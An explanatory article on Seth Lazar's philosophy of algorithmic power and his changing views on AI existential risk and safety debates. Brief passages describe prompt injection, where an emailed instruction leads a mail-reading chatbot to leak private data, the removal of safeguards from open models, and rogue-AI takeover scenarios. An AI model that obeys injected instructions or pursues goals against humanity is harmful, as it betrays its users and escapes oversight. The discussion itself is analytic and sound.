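# Seth Lazar on AI, political power and existential risk

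## Who is Seth Lazar, and how does he think AI gives some people power over others?

Seth Lazar is a moral and political philosopher who studies artificial intelligence. He is a professor at Johns Hopkins University's School of Government and Policy and the founding director of the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, a research group mainly of philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers. He is known for his theory of how some people exercise power over others through AI, and for his arguments about how much weight AI safety should give to human extinction.

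Lazar came to AI from the ethics of war. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he completed a doctorate at Oxford in 2009 on war and the special duties people owe to those close to them. He then published a book on the protection of civilians, *Sparing Civilians* (2016), and many papers on how to act rightly under risk. From 2018 to 2021 he led the Humanising Machine Intelligence project at the Australian National University (ANU), where he launched the MINT Lab in April 2022. In 2025 he spent six months as a part-time visiting researcher at Google. He dates his Johns Hopkins post to 2026, although the MINT Lab dates its own move to January 2025. He now also works on alignment.

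Alignment means making AI systems act as they should. Lazar defines an aligned system as one that responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the worry about it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across more or less all cognitive tasks. A language model agent is an AI system that carries out complex tasks without direct human supervision. It uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to reason and to operate other software, such as a web browser.

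Lazar set out his theory of power in his 2023 Tanner Lectures on AI and Human Values at Stanford. Oxford University Press is due to publish them as *The Algorithmic City: Power, Justice, and AI*, with commentaries by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Renée Jorgensen, the sociologist Marion Fourcade and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and a response from Lazar. He had submitted the final manuscript by mid-2026. Both lectures are available as essays.

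### The Algorithmic City

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the written version of his first lecture, Lazar argues that political philosophy must be revised to account for computing. The American philosopher John Dewey called for a similar revision a century ago, after observing that steam and electricity had done more to change how people associate than everything that came before them. Lazar argues that philosophers cannot say how people should live together if they misunderstand how people do, and that most analytic philosophers still picture citizens who deal with one another directly, within limits that a state sets by law.

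People now do much of that dealing through what Lazar calls algorithmic intermediaries. Each consists of a computational system through which people deal with one another, such as a search engine or a social media feed, and the firm that runs it. Unlike a telephone line, which carries all communication in the same way, an algorithmic intermediary monitors what passes through it and adjusts its behaviour in response, often differently for each person. The category includes Amazon, Uber, Tinder, filtered email, the software that managers use to track warehouse workers, and Aladdin, the platform on which the finance company BlackRock manages trillions of dollars. It excludes a statistical model that a judge consults before granting bail, since no one communicates with anyone else through it. Lazar calls the whole network of social relations mediated by algorithms the Algorithmic City. Its inhabitants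 are ordinary people with bodies, and its software runs on cables and servers, so he does not mean a separate "cyberspace".

For Lazar, power is the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, or beliefs and desires. Those who run an intermediary can do all of these things to its users. They can ruin a shop by demoting it in search results. They can also remove an option entirely. Meta made it impossible for users to grope each other's avatars in its Horizon virtual world by putting a boundary around each one, whereas a law would only have forbidden it. And they choose what billions of people read. Their design choices also determine how much power users have over each other, such as how easily a harasser can reach a victim. Over the years, these effects add up to changes in markets, politics and friendship.

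Lazar contrasts this with law, using an image borrowed from Dewey. Law is like the banks of a river. It sets limits within which people deal with one another as they like, though they can also break the law and risk the penalty. Intermediary power, the power held by whoever shapes the relations that run through an algorithmic intermediary, is more like the bonds between the water molecules, because it determines what those relations can be.

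Brokers, matchmakers and newspaper editors have always had some power of this kind. So did Iago, who ruined Othello by standing between him and everyone else, but he could work on only a few people at a time. A language or a legal system shapes the dealings of millions, yet nobody can rewrite it at will. Algorithmic intermediaries combine the reach of a social structure with the flexibility of an individual. Lazar's example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed so that polarising political posts would spread less. This is the most useful step in the theory, because critics of structural power have always struggled to say who ought to change a structure that no one controls. With algorithmic intermediaries, there is someone to hold responsible, though Lazar concedes that the social results often differ from what the designers wanted. It is therefore easier to hold an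 executive responsible for a decision than for all of its consequences.

Lazar defines governing an institution or community as deciding on its constitutive norms (the norms that make it what it is), putting them into practice, and enforcing them where necessary. A firm that blocks the upload of a copyrighted song is governing, because it is applying a rule about what people may share. Some uses of power don't count as governing, such as targeting you with an advertisement to influence you.

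Lazar thinks the most advanced AI systems exercise power themselves as well as serving as tools for it. His example is how Anthropic trained its model Claude. One copy of the model wrote answers, another ranked them against a written "constitution", and the developers trained the model on the rankings. The first constitution mixed clauses from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with Apple's terms of service and set no priority between them, so the model did most of the interpreting. Lazar argues that the real target of this method is the user, who finds that certain requests no longer work, although people usually describe it as a way of governing the model. Anthropic has since written a new constitution, so his mockery of that mixture is out of date, but any document of general principles leaves the model a good deal to interpret.

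### What, how and who

Lazar thinks power is not always bad but always needs justifying, and he criticises writers who think that naming it is enough to condemn it. Three objections to power hold even when the person who has it means well. If A has power over B, the risk that A will wrongly interfere with B reduces B's liberty. A's power also creates a hierarchy between them, which conflicts with relational equality, the ideal of a society whose members treat one another as moral equals. And if A has power over a whole group, its members lack what Lazar calls collective self-determination, because they are not jointly setting the terms of their shared life.

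He argues that they can be answered only by power that passes three tests. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a chapter on AI and power, he calls these tests substantive justification (the "what"), procedural legitimacy (the "how") and proper authority (the "who"). Power must be used for justified ends, "in the right way, and by the right people". *Governing the Algorithmic City* words the last test slightly more precisely, requiring that power be used by "those with the right to do so". The difference matters because a wise and kind person might seem the right person to rule without having the right to. In ordinary speech, "legitimacy" covers both the "how" and the "who", but Lazar uses "procedural legitimacy" only for the "how".

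His clearest illustration of the "who" test comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that would help human contact tracers. A central record of contacts would have done this, though with some loss of privacy. But to work properly on most phones, the apps had to use a Bluetooth protocol designed by Apple and Google, and the two companies chose a decentralised one that could not feed into manual tracing. Lazar argues that even if they weighed privacy against health correctly, the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic states. He applies the same reasoning to Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on content. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but objects that Facebook alone decided to give it that role.

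### Three problems for political philosophy

Lazar next claims that philosophers' accounts of ends, procedures and authority fit law much better than they fit software.

On authority, theorists from John Rawls to Joseph Raz have mostly asked what entitles a state to coerce people, or why anyone should obey its laws. Lazar imagines a place where neither question arises. In "Pre-Emptopolis", people spend most of their time in a virtual world where the designers have removed every option they disapprove of. Nobody can steal, hit anyone or send a message that breaks the rules. There is no coercion or obedience, because disobeying is impossible. Yet it is clearly fair to ask what gave the designers the right to choose. Lazar therefore bases authority on a right to govern instead of a right to coerce. The governed have a corresponding duty not to resist, which replaces the duty to obey in older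 theories. The thought experiment persuasively shows that the traditional theories are incomplete, but not that they are wrong about states.

The second problem concerns procedure. Law has what Lazar calls accidental virtues, moral benefits that it has only because it could not work without them. He compares this to insurance, which makes the lucky subsidise the unlucky only because nobody can tell in advance who is who. Law has to be public, since people cannot follow rules they don't know about. It also has to leave room for disobedience, and so for protest. Software can work without either, because a firm can enforce a rule without announcing it, by making the alternative unavailable or by catching every breach automatically. It can also apply a different rule to each user. If publicity and the chance to resist are worth having in the Algorithmic City, someone must build them in deliberately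 and accept the burden of doing so.

The third problem is neutrality. Liberals have long hoped that a state could justify its rules without taking sides between its citizens' ways of life. Law makes this conceivable, because people may do whatever it does not forbid, and the state need not approve. Lazar argues that the designers of an intermediary are in a different position, because nothing is possible on a platform until someone enables it, and whoever knowingly enables a practice is implicated in it. Designers must also rank things, and any ranking favours something. He adds that permissive online spaces "invariably" turn toxic, which is the weakest part of the case. He gives reasons, such as anonymity and fleeting encounters, but email is an algorithmic intermediary by his own definition, and it has stayed fairly permissive without turning toxic. He concludes only that neutrality is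 harder to reach in the Algorithmic City than under law, and that its designers should aim for a pluralism that people of differing views can accept.

### Fair attention and public reasons

In his second lecture, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2023 as *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, Lazar asks what ends the people who run a platform should pursue. The usual guide is freedom of expression. Lazar defends that freedom, but he thinks it leaves most of that question unanswered. It is a principle about when the powerful should not interfere, and a platform's designers are always interfering, since they choose the format of every post and the order in which people see it. Two platforms could protect free speech equally well and still distribute attention quite differently. Lazar argues that this distribution is a matter of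 justice because attention is scarce and the people competing for it are moral equals.

Communicative justice means promoting people's interests in communication while treating them as equals. Those interests include being heard, learning, finding one's community, acting together and being entertained. Lazar adds a collective good he calls civic robustness, which is the capacity of people subject to some power to find one another, hold the powerful to account and prepare to act. For speakers, he adapts Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, so that nobody loses an audience because of race or sex. For audiences, he gives priority to groups that society already disadvantages. He also considers how burdens are distributed, such as the policing that falls to victims when a firm leaves users to block their own abusers.

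Lazar considers the popular suggestion that platforms should simply show the newest posts first. He grants one advantage, that this puts no one in charge of judging what others say. But it leaves each user to do the sorting, and it removes the means of directing many people's attention to the same thing at once, which is how a public forms.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) develops the "how" test most fully. Lazar argues that people who govern must be able to explain their decisions, because the governed cannot authorise or check what they cannot see. Suppose a town appoints a hundred litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. Because you cannot establish the constable's authority, the order gives you no reason to comply, so the town's attempt to confer authority has failed.

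Lazar wants explanations that are mostly non-technical. A citizen of ordinary competence should be able to find out which rules an automated system applied and on what evidence, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people were responsible. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows why such explanations matter. An automated system sent out thousands of demands for the repayment of welfare benefits. A class action revealed, without anyone having to look inside a neural network, that the system had averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

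Lazar holds that rulers owe these explanations chiefly to the political community as a whole. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) treats this as his main contribution to the debate, but overstates his view in saying that the duty is not about individuals understanding their own outcomes. Lazar thinks rulers also owe explanations to the people a decision affects.

### One change to a feed

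Suppose that the firm behind a large social network lowers the rank of posts that its model expects to start angry political arguments.

Any one user will barely notice the change to the feed, but Lazar adds up small effects across a population. Shifting each voter by a fraction of a per cent can decide a close election. He measures power by its degree, its scope (how much of a person's life it affects) and its concentration, and here a single executive can order the change for a billion people. The firm is also governing, because it has set a norm about which political speech gets heard and built that norm into the feed.

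The "what" test partly supports the change, because less rage may help opponents tolerate one another. But people with a shared grievance also find each other through anger. If the model demotes posts by tenants protesting against evictions along with posts by trolls, it weakens civic robustness. If it misclassifies a minority's idiom as hostile, that group loses its audience for no good reason.

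Passing the "how" test depends on whether the firm announced the rule in advance, whether the rule treats left and right alike and the owner's posts like everyone else's, and whether outsiders can audit the results. People must also be able to resist the change, but posts attacking the new ranking are themselves angry political posts, so the ranking would hide them.

Even if the firm got all of this right, it would still fail the "who" test, because nobody who lives under the rule authorised the firm to make it. It is also unclear who could give that authority. A national regulator answers to only some of the users, and Lazar admits that the transnational character of the Algorithmic City poses deep challenges for democratic authority. Switching to a chronological feed would not avoid this problem, because that is also a decision about who gets heard.

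### Objections

A defender of the platforms might say that they don't need democratic credentials, because people choose to use a social network and can leave it more easily than they can leave a state.

Lazar replies, first, that one person's choice to stay affects others, for instance when the data she shares lets a firm draw inferences about people who never agreed. Second, staying confers authority only if there is a reasonable alternative. A choice between two badly governed platforms gives authority to neither, so we need the three tests anyway to know what a reasonable alternative would be. Third, "take it or leave it" is hardly how equals address one another. The second reply is the strongest. Lazar suggests instead that rulers gain some authority when people could resist them with little effort or risk and choose not to. This is less secure, because a user may keep quiet on the grounds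 that one more protest would change nothing, which is very close to the reason he gives for discounting her consent.

Another objection is that accuracy may matter more than explanation, since most patients would choose a mysterious medical treatment over one that doctors understand if it worked better. Lazar answers that the same reasoning would equally excuse a wise dictator. He adds that the medical case is special because trials can verify the treatment, and patients have grounds to trust doctors, whose interests match their own. Much automated government lacks these features. For example, no trial can establish whether a defendant whom a judge kept in jail would have offended if released.

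In "No Right to an Explanation" (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, both affiliates of Lazar's MINT Lab, argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to the lab's notice of the paper. Part of this criticism does not apply to Lazar's version, because he asks that officials and firms be able to explain their systems to the public and its representatives, not that they explain every decision to every person. He had also partly answered the feasibility objection in his 2022 paper, where he argued that the procedural explanations he wants were already technically possible, provided that firms could not use trade secrecy to withhold them.

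One might also object that the stakes are too low, since a platform can close your account but can't imprison or conscript you as a state can. Lazar agrees that states have far more power for now, and that it would be a mistake to treat the two as equal. But he expects the gap to narrow as people come to reach public services, and each other, through AI. The companies trying to build AGI would narrow it further. He says their researchers tend to assume that their one moral task is to make AGI do what people want, which at best meets the "what" test. That leaves open who chooses the values, and on what basis a private laboratory can consider itself authorised to build AGI at all.

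## Why did he argue in 2023 that extinction should not be the priority of AI safety?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar replied on 30 May in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), written with Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan.

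Lazar and his co-authors accepted that the advances of 2023 had perhaps made it more likely that some future system would "go rogue and wipe out humanity", but they mainly argued that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. They added that concentrating on rogue AI might make those other risks worse, and that the remedies proposed by people warning about it would serve the industry. These claims need separate evidence, and several replies to Lazar answer one of them as though it were another.

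### Rogue people and rogue machines

Lazar and his co-authors thought the phrase "extinction from AI" suggested an autonomous machine. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely than such a machine to do the same harm, and to do it much sooner.

The disagreement is partly about wording, because the statement does not mention rogue AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to extinction in the literature. The first is accidents and misuse, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen with AI's help, and the second is AI systems that pursue their own goals. Someone could therefore accept everything Lazar says about rogue humans and still sign the statement.

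The claim about timing is plausible, but it lowers the priority of rogue AI only if defences against malicious people would also work against a rogue AI. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar come close to assuming this in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They argue in a footnote that aligning models cannot stop well-resourced attackers, who can train or modify their own, and that the question of whether it would stop a rogue AI is therefore "moot". That doesn't follow, because a company that cannot align a stranger's model can still try to align its own, which may be the most capable in the world. A rogue AI may also be worse than a person with the same tools. Bengio (2024) points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that armies have mostly avoided biological weapons because an epidemic can spread back to the side that started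 it. That risk would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity.

Some critics in the press went further than Lazar, arguing that AI threatens our existence only in combination with human failings, such as malice or recklessness, so we can work on those failings without studying AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that separate groups of researchers could together create a danger even if none of them were reckless. If we also count their lack of coordination as a failing, then human failings cause every technological disaster, and the advice to reduce them is empty. We would also have to study the takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter.

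### Who gains from the warning?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argue that the history of technology shows the greatest risks come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power. The executives who signed the statement were best placed to do that. One of them, OpenAI's Sam Altman, had proposed that a government agency license AI companies, and licences can favour established firms over newcomers that can't pay for lawyers and testing. In their reply, they warned against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

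This applies to only some of the signatories and one kind of remedy. Hinton had just left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy executives have usually played dangers down, and Bengio says the technology lobby has mostly worked to block or water down regulation. A licence also puts a firm under supervision, so its effect depends heavily on who writes the conditions. Bengio shares the worry about concentrated power, and suggests that governments force AI companies to give board seats to civil society and independent scientists.

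None of this shows whether the danger is real, since a warning can be true even if it is convenient for the person who gives it. But creating a danger does not give anyone the right to decide what everybody else should do about it, a point about legitimacy that fits Lazar's theory of power.

The reply also argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and that otherwise the threat was hardly as pressing as nuclear war. But a company that stops alone may give the lead to a rival that cares less about safety. This is a fair defence only for a company that is pressing for rules to stop everyone at once. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, called for a six-month pause in March 2023, no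 leading laboratory joined.

### Less urgent, or less important?

Lazar argued that a global priority should be both important and urgent. When he wrote, the COVID-19 pandemic was continuing and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. AI was already doing concentrated harm, and would deepen inequality and help unscrupulous governments and firms to curtail people's freedom. By contrast, he and his co-authors supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would need a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. They argued that we could reduce the present harms without waiting for that advance, and asked why anyone should trust us with future risks if we would not do the hard work of dealing with the ones we have.

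They offered no evidence of what the signatories believed about timing, and at least some experts believed otherwise. NPR (2023), reporting on the statement, quoted one whose estimate had fallen from between 30 and 50 years to perhaps five. More importantly, an advance nobody can foresee might come next year as easily as in thirty years. Bengio recalls that before ChatGPT most AI researchers, including him, thought abilities like its were decades away. By 2026 Lazar was telling audiences that AGI might kill us all.

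The argument also bases urgency on when the harm will arrive, but it should depend on how soon the work has to start. As Bengio says, laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and AGI is twelve years away, negotiations have to start within two years. I hesitate to call this the crux of the dispute, because both sides could accept it and still disagree about how far away AGI is.

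The claim that other AI risks are as important as extinction is harder to defend than the claim that extinction is less urgent, because people can recover from most disasters but not from extinction. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) cites the rule in risk management that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI, he suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in ten million flights. In a 2023 survey that Bengio cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to eight million.

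Price was criticising an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed such concerns as fearmongering. His rule is a weaker objection to Lazar, because it is about which risks we may ignore, not which to tackle first. To rank them, we would also need to know how much good an extra year of work on each would do. The reply had some merit on this question, since in 2023 officials knew much more about auditing a welfare algorithm than about controlling a superhuman machine, though that ignorance is also a reason to fund research.

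### Does anyone want it built?

Lazar and his co-authors argued that the future of AI is "fundamentally within our collective control", perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. They therefore thought that, besides asking the public which rules a "god-like AI" should follow, someone should ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants to create one.

This argument has held up better than the others, and people who fear extinction can use it too. Polls from the time suggest that Americans did not much want such systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites one in which 61% thought AI threatened humanity's future. A campaigner's post, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, cites another from September 2023 in which 63% wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI. The campaigner admits that answering a poll takes little commitment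 and that most Americans probably don't feel strongly yet.

Control is the more doubtful part. Swoboda and colleagues consider the popular argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop a dangerous AI, and they think the best chance comes before anyone builds it. But people would have to recognise the danger in time, and every capable developer would have to hold back. AI is within our collective control in much the way that carbon emissions are, which people cause but have found very hard to stop.

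Still, the two sides were closer than the titles of their pieces suggest. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. They endorsed the precautionary principle, including concrete steps against risks that had not yet appeared, and wanted institutions that could handle both new and old dangers. The MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk* presents work on better-understood risks as the best way to avoid existential risk. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, listed bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among AI's urgent risks, and told people to think "yes/and" instead of "either/or".

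### The evidence on distraction

"Yes/and" works only if attention to extinction does not take attention away from everything else. Many critics in 2023 thought it did, a complaint Lazar later rejected.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support in government policy for the claim that concern about existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in this debate, but readers can check the government actions themselves. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs.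 For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read five about either its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

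The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm did not fall and, if anything, rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. One result in the second study suggested that the headlines might distract people from immediate harms. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest study found no such drop, and people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

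This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the critics' concern, which was limited attention, because participants can give two risks high scores without having to choose between them, while ministers have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space.

Another reason Lazar gave for not "alarming the public" was that it is better to tell people what to do than what to fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives this some support. In a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and the risks to jobs and children were the most effective. People who want action on extinction may therefore do better to raise other issues first.

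### AI safety on whose terms?

In July 2023 Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published the editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. They noted that the big AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions. They thought only a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system's risks together with the people, firms and institutions around it, could limit AI's current and potential dangers.

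A model that refuses every harmful request its developer tries on it may be fairly safe as a plain chatbot. But if the same model is connected to people's email, as Google's chatbot Bard was, an attacker could send a message containing instructions, which the model might follow when it reads the inbox, handing over the user's private data. Narayanan and colleagues use this danger, known as prompt injection, to show that a model's training should not be the main defence in such a product. A technical researcher could rightly answer that the developer ran the wrong tests, but to choose the right ones, the developer has to know what the model will be connected to, who might attack it and what they would want.

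Safety engineers reached a similar view long ago by studying accidents. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies this view to AI. It argues that training a model on human feedback may make it more reliable but cannot show that it is safe, because safety is a property of the whole system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons from past disasters, such as giving safety staff senior posts and rewarding "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for flaws in plans.

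Lazar saw some value in technical work. He, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor credit training on human feedback with largely stopping chatbots from producing offensive text unprompted, which had kept earlier models off the consumer market. It also helps against casual misuse, such as a teenager generating abuse to send to a classmate. It fails against anyone with a small budget, who can pay someone to train the safeguards out of an openly available model. They conclude that we should defend the likely targets, such as social media and software, and not rely on model alignment to prevent catastrophic risks until there are fundamental breakthroughs. This advice suits disinformation and hacking better than biological weapons. Bengio notes that an attacker can develop such a weapon in secret and release it at once, while defenders are still looking for a cure.

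Critics also complained that widening the agenda would make the word "safety" meaningless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, told Semafor's technology editor that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different problems and need different names (Albergotti, 2024). In that article, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti compares the wider definition to making workplace safety inspectors responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. Nelson answered that the term had always been broad and that the British government was trying to narrow it.

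In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give a better answer. They would count as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, because the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and whom politicians treat as experts. They would then judge each project within the field on its merits. Different problems could still have separate names, as Yudkowsky wants, just as cancer and malaria do within medicine. This definition doesn't support Lazar's ranking of risks, since extinction might come first on the merits. But the editorial's claim about method doesn't depend on that ranking, because even someone who cares only about extinction needs to understand why a company in a race might release a system that its own engineers distrust.

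### The Stanford workshop

The editorial's title raises the question of who should set the goals of AI safety. In May, Lazar and his co-authors had wanted to empower groups missing from the list of signatories. Many of these groups had been warning about AI's large-scale risks for years. On 16 and 17 November 2023, he helped bring some members of the two camps together at a workshop at Stanford for AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI.

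In *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report a talk by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Mennell about a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose that you care about several independent things, but the goal you give a machine mentions only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the machine will eventually make the outcome arbitrarily bad for you, because it keeps sacrificing what you left out to gain more of what you put in. Safety researchers use results like this to explain why a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. Hadfield-Mennell applied the same reasoning to the interests of several people instead of one. If the designers of a recommender system ignore what one group cares about, that group ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the benefits. Members of the audience pointed out that real interests overlap, so the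 conclusion may not hold in practice.

Other speakers had tried involving the public in writing rules for AI models. Deep Ganguli described how Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. The model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias. Researchers at Google DeepMind had drawn up rules from focus groups with women and members of three ethnic minorities, which also differed from the developers' rules.

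The participants concluded that the best way to make AI safer was to widen the coalition working on it, and that the work was urgent. Lazar himself concluded, in the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, that setting goals such as "safety" takes deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. Widening the coalition did not settle who should have the final say. Some participants worried that keeping only the principles most people agree on would favour majorities. Others doubted whether the Google DeepMind exercise could make the resulting rules legitimate, since a leading AI developer had run it and the developer's researchers, not the focus groups, had written the rules.

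## How has his view of catastrophic risk changed since 2023?

In May 2023 Lazar and his co-authors supposed that runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could anticipate. By 2026 he was telling audiences to take seriously the possibility that AGI would kill everyone. His main writings in between do not retract the earlier argument, so readers have to infer most of the change by comparing them. His interest in who holds power over AI hardly changed, but he came to think that very powerful systems might arrive soon, which altered his view of which risks people can usefully work on now.

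### Risks we understand

In *What, if Anything, Should We Do, Now, About Catastrophic AI Risk?* (2024), a lecture he gave in several countries, Lazar began with the puzzle that presidents, scientists and industry leaders were worried about an AI catastrophe, yet at least five of the world's seven most valuable companies were trying to build AGI, the technology many of them feared. He separated the risks of existing systems, and of incremental improvements to them, from risks that would arise only after a significant scientific breakthrough.

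He put existing systems first, "not due to their greater stakes" but because people must understand a technology before they can reduce its risks without sacrificing too much. For hypothetical systems, he recommended building resilient institutions and research communities that could adapt as knowledge grew.

In 2023 he had argued that AI's other risks were as important as extinction and more urgent. The lecture's ranking depended on the assumption that AGI would take a breakthrough, not on the claim about importance. If ordinary improvements to existing systems were enough, the dangers of AGI would belong with the risks to tackle first, and Lazar could change his ranking without changing his principle. That is roughly what happened over the following year.

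### Could a safe AGI end self-government?

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), Lazar and Alex Pascal, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, returned to the 2023 reply's question of whether anyone should build AGI at all. They complained that public debate had dealt only with guardrails, while a few people at a few companies had already decided that AGI should exist. They called this "self-evidently undemocratic" and cited human cloning as proof that societies can decline to develop a technology.

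The comparison with cloning is weak, because no large industry had staked its future on cloning people. It also isn't obvious that companies need public permission to invent things, since nobody voted on the smartphone. The argument has to rest on the scale of AGI's effects, because choosing to build something that could reorganise every part of public life is more like changing a constitution than launching a product.

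The essay's more original argument concerns an AGI that works as intended. If it is better than most people at all cognitive tasks, it will probably be better at governing too. Clubs, schools and government agencies would then have good reason to give it that work. If it did the work well, people would be tempted to let it choose which problems to tackle and eventually set society's priorities. Lazar and Pascal call this "an absent-minded walk down a political primrose path", and it would never require the AGI to disobey anyone.

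They think an off switch would not help much, because decades of automation research have found that people who only supervise a machine tend to fail at the critical moment. A slightly fuller version of the essay, *AGI and Democracy* (2024), adds that our deference to machines might become irreversible, which would arguably make it an existential risk even if nobody died.

Democracies already delegate a great deal to courts and central banks, so delegation alone does not end self-rule. It matters more whether citizens could take the powers back, which would get harder as they lost practice in using them. The essay's main proposal is a well-funded public alternative to the companies' AI, which Lazar and Pascal want so that citizens have more say in how AGI is built. But it would do little to prevent that loss of practice, because people would be just as tempted to defer to a public AGI as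 to a private one.

### Ethics within the technological horizon

In April 2025 Lazar published an essay defending anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems early enough to change its design. Critics of this approach raise moral and epistemic objections. On moral grounds, they argue that discussing the effects of very powerful AI helps companies advertise it, and that forecasts of doom distract from present harms. They also argue that such forecasts give no guidance for the more likely futures in which humanity survives but society changes permanently, a complaint Lazar and Nelson had themselves made in 2023.

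The epistemic objections are that people are bad at predicting complex social events and that writers on technology lapse into technological determinism, the belief that you can predict a technology's effects from its internal properties alone. For example, early critics of the internet reasoned that because recommendation algorithms could trap people in "filter bubbles", they would.

Lazar says much of the theory of existential risk is deterministic in this sense. Some of its proponents think superintelligent AI will end human life unless some profound discovery comes first, and that they can know this without knowing anything about the world it arrives in. This fairly describes some writers, but reasoning from a technology's properties isn't always a mistake. An engineer who knows nothing about a town's politics can still predict what will happen to the town if the dam above it bursts.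 The two sides disagree about whether superintelligence would overwhelm our institutions in the same way, so calling the theory deterministic does not refute it.

Lazar argues that we can't avoid anticipatory ethics, because a technology may do serious harm before anyone finds a remedy. He thinks it is especially appropriate under four conditions:

- technical progress is rapid;
- the gap between a discovery and its use throughout society could be small;
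- the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad;
- people have ways to influence those outcomes in advance.

In his case for rapid progress, Lazar gives his clearest explanation of why he expects more from AI than he once did. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses the same amount of computation on each, even if one token decides the course of an argument. It also builds on what it has already written, so it tends to continue from a bad start instead of going back. Lazar thought one could once plausibly argue that these two facts limited what such models could do. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, can use more computation on the hard parts and abandon a line of thought that fails. He concluded that it was hard to set any confident upper limit on what this kind of AI could do.

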